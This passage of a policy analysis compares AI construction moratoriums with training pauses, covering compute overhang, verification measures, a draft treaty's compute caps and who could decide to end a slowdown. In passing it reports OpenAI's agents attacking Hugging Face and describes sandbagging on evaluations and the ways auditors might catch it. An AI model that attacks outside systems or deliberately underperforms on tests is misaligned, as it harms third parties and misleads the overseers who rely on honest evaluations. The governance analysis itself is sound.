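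Developers have also been training for longer, which needs no extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026 and expects slower growth later. Epoch AI's dashboard, however, still describes the growth in training compute and power as likely to continue through 2030.

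None of these forecasts implies that AI progress would stop. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the difference. It also expected AI to automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. That would shorten the period before AI can do one-month tasks, which is where Whitfill and colleagues find some of the longest delays.

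If compute were growing only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a one-year moratorium would delay frontier AI by about 3 months in the simple model, because it would prevent less growth. Under strict proportionality, the delay would still be close to a year, though a year would bring less progress than on a faster trend.

### Pausing training while construction continues

During a training pause, by contrast, developers stop making more capable models, but compute keeps accumulating. At 2.5-fold growth a year, installed compute rises by 11 percent during a six-week pause and 58 percent during a six-month one. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would gain 17 percent in six weeks and double its compute in six months.

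A developer can recover some of the lost time once training resumes, because it has more chips than when the pause began. After a six-week pause, it has 11 percent more chips, and if it can use them all in the same run, a run that would have taken 90 days takes 81. That recovers 9 of the 42 days lost. After a six-month pause, the same run takes 57 days, which recovers 33 of the roughly 180 days lost. The developer could instead use the extra chips to train a larger model, which would arrive later but be more capable.

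The lasting delay depends mostly on what happens to research. If a pause stops only the largest training runs, scientists can keep improving algorithms in small experiments. Effective compute then continues to grow on schedule, and the first full-size run after the pause can return to the old trend. Developers would still lose some progress, because they learn from large runs and use new models to help build the next ones. If algorithmic research stops too, they also lose the improvements it would have produced during the pause.

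| What happens for one year | New frontier models during the year | Lasting delay if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Lasting delay if it grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stops growing; research and training continue | Yes, but less capable than they would have been | 5.5 months | 4.1 months |
| The same, but new chips replace old ones in existing buildings | Yes, slightly less capable | 3.7 months | 2.8 months |
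| The same, but half of the blocked compute opens elsewhere | Yes, slightly less capable | 2.1 months | 1.6 months |
| Large training runs stop; research and construction continue | No | None after a full-size run finishes | None after a full-size run finishes |
| Training and algorithmic research stop; construction continues | No | 6.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Everything stops | No | 12 months | 12 months |

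The figures are based on the assumptions that compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that algorithmic progress does not depend on compute. Under these assumptions, when algorithms improve faster, a halt to construction delays frontier AI less and a halt to research delays it more. If AI systems are now speeding up the search for better algorithms, a government that wants to delay dangerous capabilities gains more from slowing that search than from halting data center construction.

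A pause on large runs would have a benefit despite the zeros in the table, because for a year nobody would have a more capable model to release, misuse or lose control of. A construction halt would not guarantee this, since developers might already have enough compute to train the next dangerous model.

### Would progress jump after a pause?

A training pause builds up compute overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes as how much leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. AI Impacts suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a one-year pause adds 0.4 orders of magnitude, and a five-year pause adds 2, or a hundredfold.

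People who worry about overhang think a pause could make AI more dangerous. Without a pause, developers train a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can discover a problem while it is still small. After a long pause, they could skip several steps. Researchers, regulators and the public would then face a much more powerful system without having learned from the ones in between.

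The size of the jump depends partly on how much computing power grows during a pause, and people often get that arithmetic wrong. In a comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reader imagines a three-year pause in which three new generations of chips appear, each four times better than the last, so that the same money buys 64 times as much computing. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, or about 3.3-fold over three years. Installed compute would grow more, because companies would also buy many more chips, but at current rates it would grow about 16-fold, still well short of 64-fold.

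The overhang from a short pause is small. Compute grows by 11 percent in six weeks and 58 percent in six months, whereas numbered GPT generations have typically been separated by a hundredfold increase. Algorithms also improve during a pause if research continues. With algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year, the combined gains would raise effective compute by about 26 percent after six weeks and to 2.7 times its starting level after six months.

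*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, factories, research and supporting infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field, so some bottlenecks would remain after the ban on training ended. This is persuasive for a pause of several years, which would give investors time to change their plans, but weaker for a short one. Chip orders held up after Amodei's call for pacing in September, and companies want new chips to serve customers even if nobody trains a better model.

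Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for earlier cases in which a technology leaped forward after a halt because its inputs had kept improving, and found none, which is somewhat reassuring. A reader of the article on AI Impacts' blog objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself. AI may instead be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the historical cases are weak evidence about AI. Whether compute or research is the bottleneck is disputed, and the answer affects both how long a construction halt would delay AI and how dangerous the aftermath of a training pause would be.

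AI Impacts also asks whether a laboratory that resumes training would catch up with the old trend or continue at the old rate from where it stopped. The worst jump would happen only if it fully caught up. A government or a group of companies could prevent that jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps at the end of a pause. This would lengthen the delay and restore some of the intermediate models that researchers could learn from.

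Overhang also matters less if developers use the time to improve safety techniques, because a sudden gain in capability is less dangerous when those techniques have improved by the same amount. Amodei expects extra time with today's models to produce such improvements, and the chips that would otherwise train a new model could run many safety experiments. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems, so researchers who study existing ones would eventually learn little more. That is a reason to prefer a pause when current models already show the dangerous behavior, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

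A construction moratorium can also produce a jump in AI capabilities. If algorithms keep improving while compute is scarce, the chips that arrive afterward will run much better software. The jump would be slower than after a training pause because companies would still have to finish the buildings, but the moratorium itself would not prepare anyone for it.

### Effects on the public and on AI research

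The two slowdowns affect ordinary users in nearly opposite ways. A construction halt makes AI services scarcer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. With no new data centers, companies would have to raise prices or limit use, and moving chips to training would make the shortage worse.

A halt that kept new chips out of service would hold back public use of AI more than training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips, as well as calculations per second.

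A training pause, by contrast, frees chips to serve customers. People would have to wait for better models but could use the existing ones more, probably at lower prices. A pause that also covered the use of existing models would lose this advantage, but few proposals ask for that.

AI-assisted research falls in between. Coding agents run on the same chips as customer services and experiments. Epoch AI found in October that spending on such agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. The supply of compute can't grow nearly that fast, so the growth in spending will have to slow soon, and a construction halt would make that happen earlier.

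A pause on large training runs alone might speed up algorithm research, because it would free chips for the AI agents that search for better algorithms. Those algorithms would then be ready when training resumed. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to address this problem, but older models could still use the freed chips to continue the search.

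## Which kind of slowdown could a government verify, enforce and end?

A government can check and enforce a construction moratorium with the officials and records it already has, but it learns almost nothing about AI models by doing so. A safety pause concerns the models themselves, so checking one requires access to a developer's training plans, test results and staff. Some proposals combine the two by having officials count chips and inspect data centers to control what developers train there. Either kind of slowdown is hardest to end when ending it depends on a finding that AI is safe.

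### What an inspector can see

A large data center is nearly impossible to hide, since its developer needs permits and usually a grid connection, and anyone can photograph the site. If a company breaks a moratorium, a court can order the builders to stop and the utility can refuse to supply power. But a developer can avoid a moratorium by staying just below the size limit, generating its own power where the halt covers only grid connections, or building where no moratorium applies.

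An inspector inside a finished data center can't tell by looking at the chips whether they are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. The building's size is also a poor guide to whether it could exceed a limit on training. A 49-megawatt data center full of AI chips, just too small to be covered by New York's halt, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed. That is the most that one draft treaty would normally allow for a training run anywhere in the world.

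The hard part of verifying a safety pause is finding out what the company is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the work into three tasks: locating compute, confirming that known compute is not performing a large training run, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Only the first resembles a building inspection. The other two require someone to examine computer logs, question staff and check that the tested model is the one the company uses. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might be able to do some of this. However, the public learned about Anthropic's postponed training run from Anthropic itself.

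Checking compliance is easier within one country because a government can demand records and punish anyone who falsifies them. Rival states cannot rely on each other's records, so an international pause would need inspectors or monitoring devices that both sides trust.

### Measures that connect chips to models

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the highly specific supply chain for AI chips a significant source of leverage for restraining AI. Governments could use this leverage in several ways.

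A register of chip clusters would list where the chips are, how many there are and who owns them. Unlike a register of building permits, it would identify the buildings that matter for frontier AI. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took a step in this direction by setting a threshold for data centers at 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or a site of roughly 110 megawatts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

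A reporting threshold applies to the training run instead of the building. Biden's order set one at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. Regulators can calculate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, but they usually depend on the developer for these figures.

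A compute cap prohibits computation above such a threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a version in which the hardware itself reports to both the organization responsible for it and an international agency how much computation it performs. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

Export controls determine which countries can obtain chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes denying advanced chips to any state whose rules for frontier AI lack international certification. The federal moratorium bill contains a similar ban that also depends on countries' labor and environmental laws. A foreign developer could get around an export ban by renting chips in another country over the internet, so Amodei also wants limits on remote access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists Match, AI Overwatch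 and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports as part of this effort.

The most demanding measure is monitoring data centers, using inspectors or devices to check what the chips are doing. With reliable monitoring, a government could let a data center serve customers but forbid it to train new models.

| Measure | What officials measure | Who checks | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
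| Register of chip clusters | Number, type and location of chips | A national agency or foreign inspectors | Hide chips, or spread them across many small sites |
| Reporting threshold | Operations in a training run | A regulator, mainly from the developer's figures | Stay just below it, or improve the model in ways it does not count |
| Compute cap | Operations in a run, or compute held by a developer | Auditors, or devices in the hardware | Find better algorithms, or train on undeclared chips |
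| Chip export controls | Shipments and their final users | Customs and licensing officials | Smuggle chips, or rent them abroad |
| Monitored data center | Whether chips are training or running models | Resident inspectors or monitoring devices | Disguise training as inference, or use an unmonitored site |

### A treaty that would cap training

A draft treaty from MIRI's governance team combines most of these measures (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

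| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other training run | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Small training run | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Operating a chip cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility open to monitoring |

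Countries would have 120 days to gather all such clusters into declared facilities and register them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors at the facilities would read the training code and allow only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

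Together, the limits on chips and training runs mean that a group with a small undeclared cluster could break the ban only very slowly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, they take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. They would draw about 18 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the 20 megawatts in the federal moratorium bill. The treaty would therefore regulate sites far too small for any construction moratorium to cover, but existing large data centers could keep running today's models.

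The training cap is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since many are free to download and inspectors could not recall them.

Better algorithms would gradually make the cap ineffective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, will achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The coalition could lower its thresholds, but it would have to shrink the permitted clusters at the same rate, and within three years a single H100 would exceed the limit.

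The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites decentralized training methods as an example of research that could endanger verification. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because ideas can't be tracked by serial number the way chips can. It is also the most intrusive part, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers.

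Arms control offers some precedent for the numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Other countries can measure a nuclear explosion from far away because it shakes the ground. Inspectors would need to be much closer to identify a training run, because a data center that is only serving customers also uses a great deal of electricity.

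### Limiting how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project looked for rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for a treaty. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options:

- **A temporary pause:** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Minimum shares:** At least 70 percent of a company's compute would serve outside customers, and at least 25 percent would go to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. At most 5 percent would remain for research on capabilities.
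- **Older models:** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's proposed waiting period is 60 to 90 days.
- **A risk limit:** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below about 1 percent a month.

The project would start with the simplest option and move to harder ones, choosing either minimum shares or older models. Auditors with employee-level access would check how companies used their compute. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough.

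Companies could try to get around the rule on shares by paying a customer to generate training data with their models, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The project would ban both. It would also require companies to publish safety research, which would discourage them from disguising capabilities work as safety research because competitors would get the results for free. But researchers may avoid using a company's best code in an experiment if they then have to publish it. The project suggests starting with a 5 percent minimum for published safety research and allowing some exceptions.

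A minimum share does not limit the total compute that goes to capabilities research. Suppose a company uses half its compute for this research and the rule cuts that to 5 percent. If the company's total compute then triples every year, 5 percent of it will equal the original half after about 25 months. A share rule would therefore slow this research for longer if data center construction also slowed, though the government could get the same result by tightening the shares.

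The risk limit comes closest to what the project is meant to control. It would let a company move faster when it had good evidence of safety and require more caution when its models misbehaved. But the 1 percent figure is still very high. If three companies each ran that risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

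Risk estimates also leave more room for favoritism. An auditor can show that a company exceeded its compute share, but a risk estimate depends on judgment. Companies would press the assessors for a low estimate, and a government could press them for a high one to punish a company it disliked. A simple rule such as a fixed compute share is harder to abuse in this way, but it would slow development mostly while models were still relatively weak. The project would rather slow development later, when the risk is greater.

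Any of these rules would work for only a limited time if the United States acted alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project expects about a year, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and so would slow down too.

### Plan A and its critics

For a longer slowdown, the AI Futures Project recommends an agreement between the US and China. In the Plan A scenario of its *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

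*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country first declares its compute. The whole world then pauses new training runs, probably by verifying that data centers only run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule that frontier companies must publish their algorithms. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that data centers serving customers would stay private.

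Plan A also includes an infrastructure slowdown. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would auction a limited number of permits for new compute and robots and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. This construction limit would partly serve the same purpose as a safety pause, whereas New York issues or withholds its permits for reasons unrelated to AI models.

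Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. Rodriguez and Cox published a list of steps with their interview of him. An early step would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development.

The plan's main danger is compute overhang. If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries could turn a huge stock of chips to AI research at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how high the risk would be without the plan. If someone already thinks AI is 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, the stored chips can add little risk. But if the risk without the plan was only 10 percent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented runaway progress, the stored chips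 could raise it substantially.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could disable the other's new compute if the deal broke down. In Forethought's illustration, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and fits them with chips that stop working unless China keeps sending an encrypted message. Congress seems unlikely to agree to this, and companies seem unlikely to invest in such data centers.

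*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but includes no real procedure for making decisions together. The MIRI draft does include one. The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that acts only when both agree, and either could veto its technical body's decisions. This arrangement makes clear who decides, but the council could easily deadlock.

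### Compute caps or capability thresholds

The case for capability thresholds is that governments care about what a model can do, and compute is an increasingly poor guide to that. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that most regulation of frontier AI assumed better models came from larger pretraining runs. Developers were already getting better results from "reasoning" models, which use more compute when they answer a question. According to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, a system's abilities also depend on its scaffolding, the software and tools that developers build around a model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, is further evidence that compute is a poor guide to ability.

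The change matters most for rules that cover only pretraining. Under the MIRI draft, reinforcement learning and other later training count toward the limits, so a developer couldn't escape them by shifting compute to those stages. But a count of training operations doesn't include the compute a finished model uses to think longer, or that thousands of copies use when they work together. Scher and colleagues accept that this could weaken their draft treaty if governments waited too long.

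They would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose compute because, before training, "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what a model will do. A regulator can calculate in advance how much compute a planned training run will use, but it can test a model only once some version of it exists. By then the developer may already be using the model, or someone may have stolen it. The model may also do harm during the test.

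Tests can also mislead, because a company might train its model to perform badly on purpose (known as sandbagging). The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of deception. Mowshowitz worries more about written risk assessments. He points out that Anthropic keeps one safety framework to comply with a California law and another as its own policy, and concludes that a company could write one document for the regulator and follow a different one.

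A government can use compute to decide which models to test, and use the test results to decide which to stop. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls for outside tests of models above a compute threshold. Anthropic's accompanying framework sets that threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The tests would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. Anthropic wants to review these figures at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

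A compute threshold that is set too low does less harm if it triggers tests than if it caps training. Some developers would pay for unnecessary tests, but a cap would ban harmless models. A threshold that is too high is dangerous either way, because a training run below it could produce a dangerous model that nobody tests.

### Who can judge that a slowdown should end?

New York's construction halt ends when the state completes its environmental study. State officials know how to assess water use, noise and demand on the grid, and anyone can see whether they have finished. The study will not show whether AI models are safe, so the halt will end even if the models have become more dangerous in the meantime.

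The federal moratorium would end with an act of Congress, which is just as easy to confirm. Congress is the right body to settle the bill's conditions on subsidies and wealth sharing, because these are choices between competing interests, but it has no special ability to judge whether humans can control a model. It could also lift the moratorium for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a recession or industry pressure.

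A finding that AI is safe would be the most relevant condition for ending a slowdown, but no institution is yet clearly competent to make that finding. Developers know their models best, but they lose money while they wait. OpenAI kept the decision to resume training after its September pause for itself. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several outside assessors. METR has already published a risk report using information from companies, but the report lacks the kind of numerical estimate a risk limit would need.

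MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting its proposed treaty include an established consensus on methods for aligning superintelligence and a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years. Both are sensible signs of progress, but experts could disagree indefinitely about whether either had been achieved. Evaluators could more easily judge a narrower condition, such as whether OpenAI had fixed the behavior that led its agents to attack Hugging Face. Meeting that condition would not rule out other dangerous faults.

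When the evidence is unclear, Amodei's waiting period would favor the developer, because it would expire on schedule unless an agency found a reason to extend it. His capability thresholds would instead keep a model on hold until safety had improved, provided that the agency used its power. Diario TI names CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, as the kind of agency that could set those thresholds.

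The table shows how the power to stop something differs from the ability to judge it.

| Who decides | What it could stop | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| A town or county | New data centers on its land | Noise, land use and local water supplies |
| A state | Construction across the state, and perhaps some AI development | Electricity costs, grid capacity and environmental effects |
| Congress | Construction, training and model releases nationwide, and chip exports | Whether the public should accept the costs and risks, with expert advice on the models |
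| An international body | Whatever its members agree to stop | Chip counts and training runs, if members admit its inspectors |

A town that wants safer AI can refuse a data center, but it has no staff who could evaluate a model and no authority over training elsewhere. States can do more. New York and California already have laws on frontier models, and the AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals.

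In the project's view, the federal government could impose a simple pause with almost no preparation. Congress may have to approve some of the project's other proposals, as well as a new agency with the power to compel audits. A president could act faster than Congress, but a later president could reverse the decision just as fast.

An international body could make a slowdown last longer, since developers would have fewer places to move to. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.
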